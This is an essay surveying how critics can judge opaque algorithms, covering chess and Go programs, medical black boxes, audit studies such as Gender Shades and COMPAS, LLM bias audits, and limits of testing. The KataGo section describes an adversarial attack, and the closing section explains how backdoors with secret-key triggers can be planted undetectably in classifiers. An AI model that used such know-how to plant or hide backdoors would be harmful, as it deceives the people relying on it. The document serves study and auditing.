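A critic may also lack a standard by which to judge a machine. In 1977 Ken Thompson of Bell Laboratories brought a chess program to a conference in Toronto. It played only one ending, king and rook against king and queen. Thompson had used a computer to work out the best move in every possible position and store the answers in an enormous table. The side with the queen ought to win, and he invited international masters to show how. Srinivasan and his co-authors quote an account by Donald Michie, a British pioneer of AI, of how the masters failed again and again because the program defended in ways they found bizarre, such as separating its king from its rook. The masters wanted to ask about its strategy, but neither the program nor Thompson could explain one, and the answer was always "It's in the table."

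The masters knew that the queen's side should win, which gave them a standard for judging the game as a whole but not a single move. They had learned from experience to keep king and rook together, so the program's move looked like a blunder. They could have proved that it was one by winning quickly, and when they could not, their rule of thumb was more likely to be wrong than the move. In a sense every move in the table has a perfect justification, because no alternative would hold out longer. But a player could check this only by working through a vast number of variations, and it contains no general idea that anyone could learn and use.

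People could still learn from the program with some effort. The American grandmaster Walter Browne later played the side with the queen and failed to win within the fifty moves the rules allow. He studied the ending, tried again, and captured the rook on the fiftieth move.

Michie was more worried about machines that do something important. He imagined two supervisors who must step in if an automated factory, transport or defence system malfunctions. When the system does the equivalent of separating its king and rook, the supervisors ask each other whether it has broken down. Unlike the chess masters, they cannot find out by playing the position out several times. Michie concluded that designers should make a system's decisions "not only scrutable but refutable". Srinivasan and colleagues turn this into a test of intelligibility, in which an explanation was intelligible to a person if that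 person can refute it. They add that failing to refute an explanation does not show that it was unintelligible, because a person may understand it and find nothing wrong with it.

AlphaGo, a Go program built by the company DeepMind, gave the best-known later example in March 2016. On the 37th move of its second game against Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, it placed a stone where hardly any professional would have. AlphaGo estimated the chance of a human playing there at about one in ten thousand. Some commentators at first thought the move was a mistake, but AlphaGo won the game. Two games later, after an unexpected move by Lee, AlphaGo made moves that commentators again thought were mistakes. This time the commentators were right, and AlphaGo lost the game.

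An observer who judged moves only by how strange they looked would have condemned move 37 along with the real mistakes. The evidence that move 37 was good is also weaker than the evidence for a move in Thompson's table, because nobody has worked out every position in Go and a player can win despite a poor move. A critic can therefore say little about a single output like this one, and has to look at the system's record over many outputs.

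### Relying on what nobody can explain

People still debate how far a good record can replace an explanation in medicine. *All Boxes Are Black* quotes a dilemma from Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern machine learning. A patient with cancer can choose between a human surgeon who cures 80 per cent of cases and a machine that cures 90 per cent but cannot explain how it works. Hinton asked whether the patient would want the machine to be illegal. Peter Wang, who runs a software company, replied that people accept the same trade-off whenever they take a pill.

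Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieves pain, and they are still uncertain how lithium steadies mood. Explanations have also misled them. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy on the theory that removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return. The theory was plausible and easy to understand, but a series of clinical trials showed that it was false. Some philosophers of medicine conclude that when little is known about causes, careful testing should count for more than explanation.

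Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, give this view a theoretical basis, which they call computational reliabilism. Doctors may believe the results of an opaque system if a reliable process produced them. The claim comes down to an inequality:

P(next results are trustworthy | the process is reliable) > P(next results are trustworthy | an unreliable process was right so far by luck)

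This is hard to deny, but a doctor still needs a way to tell which kind of process she is dealing with. For that, Durán and Jongsma rely on four indicators: comparison with known solutions and experimental data, checks on whether results depend on peculiarities of the model, a record of successes and failures in use, and the judgement of experts.

They also argue against relying on explanations from a second program. If a program produces a heat map to show which parts of a picture led a diagnostic system to its diagnosis, the doctor now needs a reason to believe the heat map, and the program that drew it may be as opaque as the diagnostic system.

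Durán and Jongsma think that doctors must still decide what to do when a system's result is trustworthy. A system might reliably detect that a premature baby has a raised risk of a dangerous infection. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once to be safe. Others, also to be safe, would wait for symptoms, because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never fall ill. Both groups can accept the prediction, and explaining the algorithm to them would not settle their disagreement.

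However, a system's reliability holds only for conditions like those in which it was established. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, imagine a system that diagnoses the severity of cancer. Some patients live in a postal district with a toxic factory, and in doubtful cases the system rightly treats that address as a sign of serious disease. Five years later the factory has closed, but the system overrates the danger to people who live there, and some of them have tumours removed that would never have harmed them. The records may not reveal the mistake, since a patient who stays healthy after needless surgery looks like a success. Véliz and colleagues think only randomised trials would expose it.

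Their example also shows what knowing the system's grounds would add. A local doctor who knew that the system relied on postal district, and who had read in the newspaper that the factory had closed, could predict the error before it hurt anyone. Testing would reveal it only after the system had misjudged some patients. Opaque medicines are less exposed to this danger because, as the same authors point out, the way aspirin works does not change over time.

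Véliz and her co-authors also object that these systems can hide value judgements. A system that recommends chemotherapy may have a trade-off between pain and length of life built into it, and patient and doctor cannot dispute a trade-off they cannot see. Durán and Jongsma propose that the system rank several suitable treatments so that the patient can choose by her own values. That helps, but whoever designs the ranking has also made a trade-off.

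The two sides are closer than their titles suggest. Durán and Jongsma say at one point that transparency is necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing reliability, which is in tension with their claim that reliabilism does not require transparency. Tested reliability is a good reason to use an opaque system on cases like those in the test, but it gives a critic much less basis for judging the system when the cases change.

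### Design and purpose

In *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, the computer scientist Joshua Kroll (2018) goes further and rejects the idea of a wholly inscrutable system. He points out that software always has makers and a purpose, and that the people who deploy it have decided it is fit for that purpose. They must have had some grounds for that decision, and critics can examine those grounds. In his view, calling the machine inscrutable is a category error, because the inscrutability results from the choices and power of the people who control the machine and is not a property of the machine itself.

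Kroll borrows a distinction from logic, where one can define a collection by a rule for membership or by a list of its members. Similarly, one can understand a system through its goals and design, or through its inputs, outputs and effects. A critic of the design would ask who set the requirements, which alternatives they rejected and why, and how they know the finished system meets the requirements. In fields such as aviation, engineers already write documents meant to convince a sceptical expert on the last point.

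Kroll applies this to lending. A model may predict repayment from how well borrowers dress, because clothing goes with income. But nice clothes do not make anybody creditworthy, and borrowers could easily exploit the rule. He says the lender should reject such a model during evaluation. He calls it malpractice for a company to run a learning program over data without asking what the result should capture, and he does not accept opacity as an excuse.

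Maya Krishnan argued in *Against Interpretability* (2020) that "interpretability" has no clear meaning when applied to algorithms, and that people usually want it for another purpose, such as detecting discrimination. They can often achieve that purpose in another way, for instance by examining the training data.

Kroll and Krishnan are right that critics have more to work with than the sceptic allows. But their methods are easier for a regulator, who can demand documents and data, than for an outsider. Kroll concedes that although records of the design process almost always exist, the people who need them generally cannot get them. He also compares software with aircraft, which are complex but still come with strong safety guarantees. Engineers can give such guarantees because they can write down beforehand what must always be true, for instance that the control surfaces move when the pilot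 moves the stick. It is much harder to write down what a general-purpose language model must always do. Nobody at OpenAI specified the message board that its agents improvised, so a critic would not have found it in the company's design documents.

Criticising a machine's makers instead of the machine also changes the complaint. A patient could show that a hospital was careless in choosing its software without showing that the software was wrong about her.

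### Are people black boxes too?

Nobody can read a doctor's or a judge's neurons, so if opacity rules out criticism of machines, it should rule out criticism of people too. In 2019, John Zerilli and colleagues asked whether critics of algorithms apply a double standard. According to Durán and Jongsma, Zerilli's group rejects the common assumptions that medical AI must be more transparent than human decision-makers and that people can effectively inspect human decisions. Durán and Jongsma add that doctors are accountable for their use of MRI scanners even though they can't fully explain how the machines work.

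*All Boxes Are Black* describes how people judge one another from the outside, dismissing one lapse as an accident but blaming the person's character as the lapses add up. The essay also observes that people are black boxes to the computer that sorts them, because it has only their data and not the circumstances behind that data.

The three usual replies are not equally good. The first is that people can answer questions. A doctor can say why she ordered a scan, but her answer may be a rationalisation she sincerely believes, so asking her does not reliably show how she decided. A machine has an advantage here, because a tester can give it the same case a thousand times with one detail changed, while a doctor would remember the earlier versions.

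A stronger reply is that people share a background. When a driver brakes because of "the child", everyone knows roughly what else would have made him brake. A critic can guess which considerations a doctor would never use, and so has some idea where the doctor will make mistakes. Nobody can guess this as confidently about a network that may have based its diagnosis on the make of the scanner.

The third reply is that people are accountable for what they do. A judge who gives a reason commits herself to it. If she refuses bail because the defendant missed two hearings, a lawyer can hold her to that reason in the next case, her decision can be overturned on appeal, and her reputation can suffer. The commitment is useful to a critic even if the stated reason is not what moved her. A network cannot be held accountable in this way, so the people who deploy it would have to make the commitment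 on its behalf, and many of them have not.

Scale is another reason to hold machines to a higher standard than people, whether or not their workings can be inspected. Doctors make different mistakes from one another, so a patient can benefit from a second opinion. But if a thousand hospitals install the same model, both opinions may well come from the same system.

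## Finding faults from inputs and outputs alone

Long before anyone audited software, social scientists found a way to criticise employers and landlords without knowing their reasons. They sent out pairs of applications that matched in education and experience but carried different names, such as Emily and Lakisha, and counted the replies. Economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development developed the method, called an audit study, in the 1970s to detect racial discrimination in housing. *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) proposed testing internet platforms in a similar way. Each user sees only their own results, so a harmful pattern may be invisible to all of them.

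### The steps of an audit

Suppose an auditor suspects a lender's system of marking down applicants with foreign surnames. The auditor first needs a standard, which might be that two applications differing only in surname should get the same answer. The auditor then writes 1,000 applications with incomes and debts like those of the lender's real customers, and submits each one twice, changing only the surname from local to foreign.

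Suppose the system gives both versions the same answer in 940 cases. In 45 of the other 60, it approves only the version with the local surname, and in 15 only the version with the foreign one. If the system favoured neither kind of surname, these 60 cases would split like 60 coin tosses, and a split at least this uneven would occur about once in 7,400 tries. The auditor can fairly rule out luck. Auditors who test many features at once must be careful, because about one in twenty features with no effect will appear significant by chance at the usual 5 per cent threshold.

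If changing a single feature changes the output, the auditor knows that the feature influences it, even without knowing how. The applicant who wanted to know whether another surname would have changed her result can therefore get an answer if the auditor can resubmit her own application with a different surname. The reason for any difference is less clear, because a surname may suggest class as well as ancestry, and the system might be responding to either.

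The experiment also doesn't show how often the system is wrong. An auditor has to measure that by comparing outputs with the right answers, and then compare the error rates for different groups. This is easy when the right answers are on record, but very hard when nobody ever learns them, such as whether someone refused a loan would have repaid it.

### Five ways to get the data

Sandvig and his co-authors describe five designs for an audit, which differ mainly in how the auditors get hold of a platform's outputs.

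| Design | What the auditors do | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Code audit | Read the program | Companies keep it secret, and reading it may not reveal how it behaves |
| Noninvasive user audit | Ask users what they saw, or collect it with their consent | Auditors do not control the inputs, so causes are hard to establish |
| Scraping audit | Send repeated automated requests and record the answers | It may break the platform's terms of service, and possibly the law |
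| Sock puppet audit | Run programs that pose as users with chosen characteristics | It carries the same legal risk and puts false data into the system |
| Crowdsourced audit | Recruit people to act as the testers | Paying enough of them costs a lot |

Black-box audits are needed because a code audit may not settle what a system does. Reddit, a discussion site, published most of the code that ranks its posts, but expert programmers still disagreed in public about what part of it did. Some resorted to feeding data into the code to see what came out.

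Sandvig and colleagues thought the crowdsourced design the most promising, largely because American law on unauthorised access to computers seemed to forbid a program from posing as a user, while paying a person to do the same thing was probably safe. The law is now somewhat clearer. Sandvig and other researchers sued the government, and in 2020 a federal judge held that breaking a website's terms of service for this kind of research is not a crime under that law. A platform can still close an auditor's account.

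### Gender Shades

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), the best-known audit of commercial AI, tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that labelled faces in photographs as male or female. The audit needed no false identities because the companies sold access to their systems. None of the three had published how accurate its product was on the standard tests for this task.

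In one existing collection of test photographs, only 4.4 per cent of the people were women with darker skin, so a system could fail on most of these women and still get a good overall score. Buolamwini and Gebru collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist decided each person's skin type on a six-point scale, and Buolamwini and Gebru counted the three lightest types as lighter and the others as darker. They judged each person's sex from names, titles and appearance.

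The products' overall error rates ran from 6.3 to 12.1 per cent. Errors within the four groups were far less even:

| Error rate, 2017 | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Luck cannot explain gaps this large. Microsoft's product misclassified roughly 56 of 271 darker-skinned women and none of about 385 lighter-skinned men. Photographic quality might explain some of the difference, since the European portraits tended to be sharper. To check this, Buolamwini and Gebru looked at South Africa alone, where the portraits were consistently good and the members had a wide range of skin types. All of the product's errors there were on darker-skinned women, 23.8 per cent of whom it misclassified. The check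 is helpful but rather limited, because only about 27 of the South African members were lighter-skinned women.

The auditors could not find out why the products failed. They suspected that the training data contained too few faces like the ones the products got wrong, but the companies' documentation did not describe that data. The audit therefore supported criticism of a pattern of outputs and left the search for its cause to the companies, which were in a position to investigate.

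The companies received the results in December 2017, about seven weeks before the public did, and all three released new versions within seven months of the audit. Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018. The error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. The gap between the best and worst groups shrank from 20.8 points to 1.5 at Microsoft and from 33.7 to 3.6 at Face++, but IBM's was still 16.7. Nobody had shared the photographs with the companies, but the 2018 paper contained enough information to rebuild the collection, so the new versions may have been tuned to this test and may do less well on other faces.

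It is also hard to say how much of the improvement was due to the audit. Raji and Buolamwini tested Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named, and found error rates for darker-skinned women of 31.4 per cent at Amazon and 22.5 per cent at Kairos. This suggests that naming companies works, but nobody had measured those two products in 2017, so they may have been improving as well. Error rates also depend heavily on what an auditor decides to count. IBM, which counted only the cases in which its system was at least 99 per cent confident, claimed an error rate of 3.5 per cent for darker-skinned women on a similar test, while Raji and Buolamwini found 17 per cent.

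These figures are now out of date. IBM left the facial recognition market in 2020, and in 2022 Microsoft announced that it would stop offering to infer a person's gender from a photograph. By then, many of the products' critics had come to doubt that companies should sort faces by sex at all. An audit that compares error rates does not test whether the task is worth doing.

### The COMPAS dispute

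COMPAS scores estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Northpointe (now part of equivant) built COMPAS from years of sociological research rather than with modern machine learning, but keeps the calculation secret. Scores run from 1 to 10, and 5 or more counts as medium or high risk. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined the scores in Broward County, Florida, where judges use them when deciding whom to release before trial.

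The reporters had less than black-box access, as they could not invent a defendant and see what score came back. As described in ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, they obtained the scores of 18,610 people through a public records request and matched them by name and date of birth with court records. For 7,214 people assessed before trial, they could see who had been charged with a new offence within two years, which they took as reoffending. The results for Black and white defendants were as follows:

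| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend, scored low | 990 | 1,139 |
| Did not reoffend, scored medium or high | 805 | 349 |
| Reoffended, scored low | 532 | 461 |
| Reoffended, scored medium or high | 1,369 | 505 |

Among people who did not reoffend, the score wrongly flagged 45 per cent of Black defendants (805 of 1,795) and 23 per cent of white defendants (349 of 1,488). ProPublica concluded that the score was biased. The score's maker, equivant, "unequivocally rejects" this conclusion in its *Response to ProPublica* and argues that the score was equally predictive for both races. This claim is supported by the same table, where 63 per cent of flagged Black defendants and 59 per cent of flagged white defendants reoffended. The criminal justice researchers Flores, Lowenkamp and Bechtel reanalysed the data and also found no evidence of predictive bias by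 race.

Both sides had done their sums correctly. The measures they chose are tied together by an identity:

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × TPR

Each symbol stands for a proportion within one group:

- p, the base rate, is the share of the group who reoffend.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who reoffend.
- TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of those who reoffend whom the score flagged.
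- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of those who do not reoffend whom the score flagged anyway.

The identity follows from counting people. In a group of N people, the score correctly flags TPR × p × N of them. For each person it flags correctly, it flags (1 − PPV) / PPV people wrongly. Multiplying these two quantities gives the number of wrongly flagged people, and dividing by the (1 − p) × N people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate.

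A score might have a PPV of 0.6 and a TPR of 0.6 in each of two groups of 100 people. In the group with a base rate of 50 per cent, 50 people reoffend and the score flags 30 of them. Those 30 are 60 per cent of all the people flagged, so the score also flags 20 of the 50 who do not reoffend, a false positive rate of 40 per cent. In the group with a base rate of 20 per cent, the score flags 12 of the 20 who reoffend and 8 of the 80 who do not, a false positive rate of 10 per cent. A person who does not reoffend is therefore four times as likely to be flagged in the first group as in the second, even though the score is equally predictive for both.

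The county could require a false positive rate of 10 per cent in both groups. If the PPV stays at 0.6, the identity then gives a TPR of only 0.15 in the group with the higher base rate. The score would flag 15 per cent of those who reoffend in that group and 60 per cent in the other, which is not obviously fairer. All three measures can be equal across the groups only if the base rates are equal or the score never flags anyone wrongly. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores with many levels.

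In ProPublica's table, the base rates are 51 per cent for Black defendants and 39 per cent for white defendants, so some conflict between the measures was unavoidable.

### Why more data could not settle it

A judge who sees a high score wants to know how likely the defendant is to reoffend, which is what positive predictive value (PPV) measures. The false positive rate (FPR) matters to a defendant who is not going to reoffend and wants to know the risk of going to jail anyway. People have to decide on moral or political grounds which measure matters more, because further records from Broward County could not settle it. They might reasonably decide differently for bail than for an offer of drug treatment.

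Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found an important error in ProPublica's dataset. ProPublica had left out people who had not reoffended if it could not follow them for a full two years, but had kept people who had reoffended even if it could not follow them for that long. This raised the apparent rate of reoffending from about 36 per cent to 45 per cent. The error made the score's PPV look better than it was, but had little effect on the false positive rate, which involves only people who did not reoffend, so ProPublica's main charge still stands. Barenstein could find the error because ProPublica had published its data.

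Even without processing errors, if the police are more likely to catch Black offenders than white ones, the true base rates may be closer together than the table suggests. The records cannot show how much closer, because they include only people who were caught.

ProPublica also made a claim about what the scores were based on. It fitted a statistical model and reported that Black defendants were 45 per cent more likely than white defendants to get a medium or high score, after adjusting for age, sex, earlier crimes and later reoffending. Readers could easily take this to mean that the formula used race or something closely related to it.

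Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, argued that ProPublica could not know this, because nobody outside the company knew how the score used age. The company's documentation describes the score as a weighted sum in which each extra year of age lowers the score by the same amount. Rudin and her co-authors plotted scores against age and looked at the lowest score at each age. These should mostly belong to people with no earlier record, whose scores depend on little besides age. If the documentation were right, the lowest scores would form a straight line. Instead, each year lowers the score by 0.056 on the company's underlying scale up to the age of about 33, but by only 0.021 after 50.

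If a statistical model handles age wrongly, it can attribute an effect of age to race, since the Black and white defendants may differ in average age. After subtracting their estimate of the age effect, Rudin and colleagues found that the COMPAS score did not necessarily depend on race. They also showed that a model using only age would be as unfair as COMPAS by ProPublica's measure. They accuse ProPublica of assuming a linear relationship between age and the score, which is not quite right, because its published model sorts defendants into three age bands. But bands that broad would also miss much of the curve in that relationship.

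Their reconstruction has the same weakness they found in ProPublica's. They had none of the answers to the 12 questions on work and education or the 10 on drug use that help determine the scores, and they admit that only the designers could verify their hypotheses. Even the number of inputs is disputed. Rudin and colleagues say COMPAS is based on 137 variables, but equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances*, a reply to a different study, calls this figure false and says the risk score uses six. Both could be partly right if the company counts each group of related questions as one input, but outsiders cannot check this.

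The COMPAS study supported a good criticism of a pattern, if the critic says which standard it violates. The study did not show why anyone received a particular score. The maker of COMPAS conceded nothing, and a Wisconsin defendant who challenged his score in court the same year lost. Researchers took up the study more readily than officials did. ProPublica's data became a standard test for new definitions of fairness, and Rudin further concluded that courts should use models simple enough to read.

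### A hidden weakness in KataGo

The rules of Go leave no dispute about who has won, so a critic who claims that a Go program has a weakness only has to beat it. Finding the weakness is difficult because the strongest programs now beat every human who plays them in the ordinary way. A thousand ordinary games would probably show nothing wrong.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) searched for a fault by training a second program solely to beat KataGo, perhaps the strongest Go program that anyone can download. Before each move, the attacking program looked ahead by querying KataGo's network for the probability of each reply in positions that might come up. The attack therefore needed the network's output probabilities for any position it submitted, whereas an opponent on a website would see only KataGo's moves. It also needed a copy of KataGo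 that did not change during training, but it did not read the network's weights or compute gradients from them.

The team's first attack, in 2022, got KataGo to pass too early, which lost it the game under the scoring rules the researchers had chosen. Many Go players objected that the attack exploited a technicality, since KataGo would have won under the rules people normally use. The researchers then trained an attacker that won without relying on this technicality. It let KataGo build a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounded the ring. KataGo did not react until it was too late to save the ring, and lost a large part of the board. This attacker won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at a setting stronger than any human.

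Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the paper's authors, learned the trick by studying the attacker's games. He then won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program without a computer's help, the *Financial Times* reported in February 2023. Most strong amateurs would see the danger to such a ring of stones at once, but nobody had noticed the program's weakness because players who are trying to play well seldom create the position.

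Unlike the criticisms that Gender Shades and ProPublica made, this one rests on a counterexample rather than a failure rate. KataGo hardly ever fails in normal use, but anyone can replay the counterexample, and it refutes the belief that a program with a superhuman record must have learned the basics of the game. Such a weakness matters a great deal in a fraud detector or a spam filter, whose opponents can also search for weaknesses, but it may not matter much in a system that nobody is trying to defeat.

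KataGo's developers responded by adding positions of this type to the program's training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this defence in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). The new version resisted the old attack, but a fresh attacker trained against it won 91 per cent of the games. The researchers also tried training KataGo and its attacker against each other for nine rounds, and building a Go program on a different type of network. Fresh attackers beat the first 81 per cent of the time and the second 78 per cent. Most of the successful attacks were new variations on the same trick with the ring. The fault remained even though the critics had described it precisely, with examples, to developers who wanted to fix it and could change every weight.

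### Language models that screen and advise

Language models have made audit studies much cheaper. Because the models take ordinary text, a researcher can change the name on a résumé and resubmit it thousands of times in an afternoon, without taking up employers' time.

An, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models*, asked five models to score about 361,000 invented résumés with randomly assigned names. The models gave women higher scores than men with similar education, experience and skills, and gave Black men lower ones. If an employer interviewed everyone above a fixed score, the difference would change a candidate's chances of an interview by roughly one to three percentage points. With so many résumés, luck can't plausibly explain even a tiny gap, and the harder question is whether the gap is large enough to matter. It may not be for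 one applicant, but a single percentage point across 100,000 applicants amounts to 1,000 people.

The result also depends on how the auditor words the request. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that a simple instruction not to discriminate removed the gaps when the rest of the request was simple too. When they added details that a real employer would include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture, and an instruction to accept only the top tenth of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 per cent, favouring Black candidates over white ones and women over men. An and colleagues found the opposite racial gap among men. The two teams used different models and requests, so both may be right. An employer could not safely rely on either result without repeating the test on its own model with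 its own instructions.

*Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on 1,000 emergency cases, half of them real. It presented each case in 32 versions that had the same symptoms but described the patient differently, and collected more than 1.7 million answers. The models recommended scans such as CT and MRI more often for patients described as rich. For some groups of gay and transgender patients, they recommended a mental health assessment six or seven times as often as doctors thought necessary.

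This audit used the doctors' judgements as a second standard. Swapping descriptions shows that a model treats two patients differently, but not whether it gives the rich patient too many scans or the poor one too few. Comparing its choices with what doctors would do helps to show which, though doctors have biases of their own.

None of these three papers reports a second round of tests to see whether the developers had responded, as Raji and Buolamwini's follow-up did. Such tests would be harder to interpret now, because developers replace their models every few months for reasons unrelated to audits. The models that scored the 361,000 résumés in An and colleagues' experiment have all had successors, and if a gap has disappeared in a successor, the developer may or may not have fixed it deliberately.

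## What outside testing cannot establish

A Go program can win any number of games and still have a weakness that a single loss would reveal. Proving that a system never fails would require accounting for every possible input, including those nobody has tried. One failure that others can repeat proves that a system fails somewhere, and that is often enough for a critic. A regulator deciding whether to allow the system onto the market needs some assurance about the other inputs.

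### Wiener's working copy

Wiener's 1961 procedure for copying a black box with a combination of white boxes shows how much engineers can do without looking inside. They had long studied circuits with regular waves, which works well for linear circuits, whose response to two signals together is the sum of their responses to each. For other circuits, Wiener recommended random noise from the shot effect, an irregularity in electric currents that arises because a current consists of separate electrons. Noise has no fixed pattern, so over time it gives the black box a great variety of inputs.

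The proportion of each white box in the copy is the average product of its output and the black box's when both receive the same noise. A condenser can do the averaging, because its voltage is proportional to the charge it has built up. For the proportions to come out right, the average product of two different white boxes' outputs must be 0, and the average square of each one's output must be 1. Suppose that the black box happens to behave like this, where w₁ and w₂ are the outputs of two white boxes:

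y = 3w₁ + 0.5w₂

The engineer does not know the 3 or the 0.5, but can measure the average of y × w₁, which is 3 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 3. Multiplying by w₂ instead gives 0.5. Wiener added that feedback devices could set each white box's level automatically, making the whole collection an "operational equivalent" of the black box. Developers now do something similar when they train one model to imitate another's outputs.

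A critic can query a copy like this cheaply, without harming anyone or alerting the owner. If the copy of a lender's system treats two similar applicants differently, the critic can confirm the fault by submitting the same two applications to the original. But the copy cannot support a complaint about the grounds of a decision, because it may work differently inside. For example, it might use an applicant's district where the original uses her surname, if the two were correlated in the inputs used to build the copy.

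The copy may also lack the original's rarest faults. Wiener's procedure combines the white boxes the engineer has chosen so as to minimise the mean square error between the copy and the original. If the original goes wrong by 10 units at one moment in a million and the copy does not, this adds only 10² / 1,000,000, or 0.0001, to the mean square error. An engineer would call the copy excellent, but a critic who studied it would never see the fault.

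The procedure also assumes that the black box stays the same. In Wiener's illustration, an experiment started at 12:15 reaches the same stage at 2:15 as one started at noon reaches at 2:00. This is true of most circuits, but not of a model that its developer updates during testing.

### Moore's theorem

Even a copy that matched a system's behaviour perfectly would not show how the original is built. Some machines have a finite number of internal states, show an output in each state, and move to a new state with each input. A machine of this kind with two states that always shows 0 behaves exactly like a one-state machine that always shows 0. Calude, Calude and Khoussainov proved in *Deterministic Automata* (1996) that merging all the states that no experiment can tell apart gives the smallest machine with the same behaviour, and that this machine is unique except for the names of its states.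 Testers can recover at most this smallest machine from behaviour alone, and the real one may have many more states.

Edward Moore, an American mathematician, showed in *Gedanken-experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956) that no finite experiment can establish everything a sequential machine would do. For any such machine and any finite experiment on it, other machines would have given the same outcome, although some further experiment would tell them apart from the original.

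The proof is simple. If the experiment used k inputs, we can build a second machine that counts its inputs, gives the same outputs as the first up to input k, and gives a different output at the next one. The experiment cannot distinguish the two machines, but one more input can. A longer experiment would detect this difference, but not one in a machine that counts further before changing its output. For example, trial software that stops working on its 31st day passes every test confined to its first 30 days.

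The imitator needs extra states to count with, so testing can rule out faults in a machine whose number of states has a known limit. Suppose a machine has at most n states and always starts in the same one, and a tester can restart it at will. If any sequence of inputs leads to a fault, the shortest one never takes the machine through the same state twice, because the tester could skip the inputs between the two visits and reach the fault sooner. The shortest sequence therefore has at most n − 1 inputs. A tester who tries every sequence of n − 1 inputs and finds no fault has proved that there is none.

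This answers the sceptic, but it rarely helps in practice. A 300-bit memory has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible states, and a language model's working memory is vastly larger. The tester also has to learn the limit from the machine's designers or its hardware, because it cannot be worked out from inputs and outputs alone.

As Calude and colleagues recount, later work on Moore's experiments found that an experimenter who cannot restart a machine may be unable to work out which state it started in, because the inputs used to find out also change the state. Someone investigating a system after an accident may be in the same position.

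### Rare faults and clean records

Suppose a fault appears only after one particular sequence of 12 symbols from an alphabet of 10. A tester may need up to 10¹² trials to find it, which would take almost 32 years at 1,000 trials a second. The machine needs only 13 states to track how much of the sequence it has received and go wrong at the end, so even a strict limit on its size would not shorten the search. For a language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 text fragments, there are 10⁶⁰ possible sequences of 12 fragments.

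Testers usually settle for a random sample instead. If a system fails with probability p at each use, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the upper limit on the failure rate at 95 per cent confidence, which is about 3/n for large n. After 3,000 trials without a failure, the limit is about 0.1 per cent. A system with that failure rate would still pass the test about one time in twenty. The table shows what this means for a system that people use ten million times a day.

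| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate left open | Failures per day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 100 |
| 30 million | 0.00001% | 1 |

The true rate may be much lower than the limit in the table, or even zero, because the test cannot rule out any rate below that limit. The limit holds only if the trials are independent and come from the same mix of cases as real use. For example, a tester who asks three thousand rewordings of one question learns little more than by asking it once.

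Another weakness of random sampling is that it measures how often failures happen by accident but not what an opponent can do. In the combination lock example, if users typed symbols at random, one attempt in a trillion would hit the code, so a low failure rate would be accurate. But somebody who knew the code could cause the failure every time.

### Backdoors that testing cannot find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays another company to train its loan classifier. The bank tests the classifier on past customers and finds it accurate. But the company has planted a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that lets anyone with a secret key get the output they want by changing an input very slightly. The company can now sell customers a service that tells them which small details to alter to get their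 loans approved.

The paper proves that some backdoors are undetectable, meaning no efficient procedure can distinguish the altered model from an unaltered one without the key. A procedure is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The proofs depend on assumptions that cryptographers widely accept but nobody has proved.

| Tester's access | Models covered | Assumption | Result |
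|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs and outputs | Any classifier | Some functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse | No efficient tester can find even one input on which the altered and original models differ |
| Everything, including weights and training data | Networks trained by one method, random Fourier features | Certain problems about high-dimensional lattices are hard | No efficient tester can tell an altered model from an honest one |
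| Everything, including weights and training data | A simple type of network with one hidden layer | Finding a faint pattern in a few of many noisy variables is hard | The same |

The black-box result covers any classifier. Someone who can read the model's internals may be able to see the backdoor, but even they could not efficiently find an input that triggers it. The two results that hold even with white-box access cover only networks with a single hidden layer, whereas developers usually adjust the weights of many layers during training. Goldwasser and colleagues call this part of their work a proof of concept and leave open whether such backdoors can survive further training. The theorems therefore do not show that someone with the weights of a large modern network could never find a backdoor. Experiments have compared what auditors find with different levels of access.

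The theorems show that no method can detect every backdoor, and that the bank cannot clear its supplier by testing, however many loans it tries. But an auditor may well find a backdoor planted by a careless company, so the paper goes too far when it concludes at one point that detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible. The theorems also do not show that any company has planted one.

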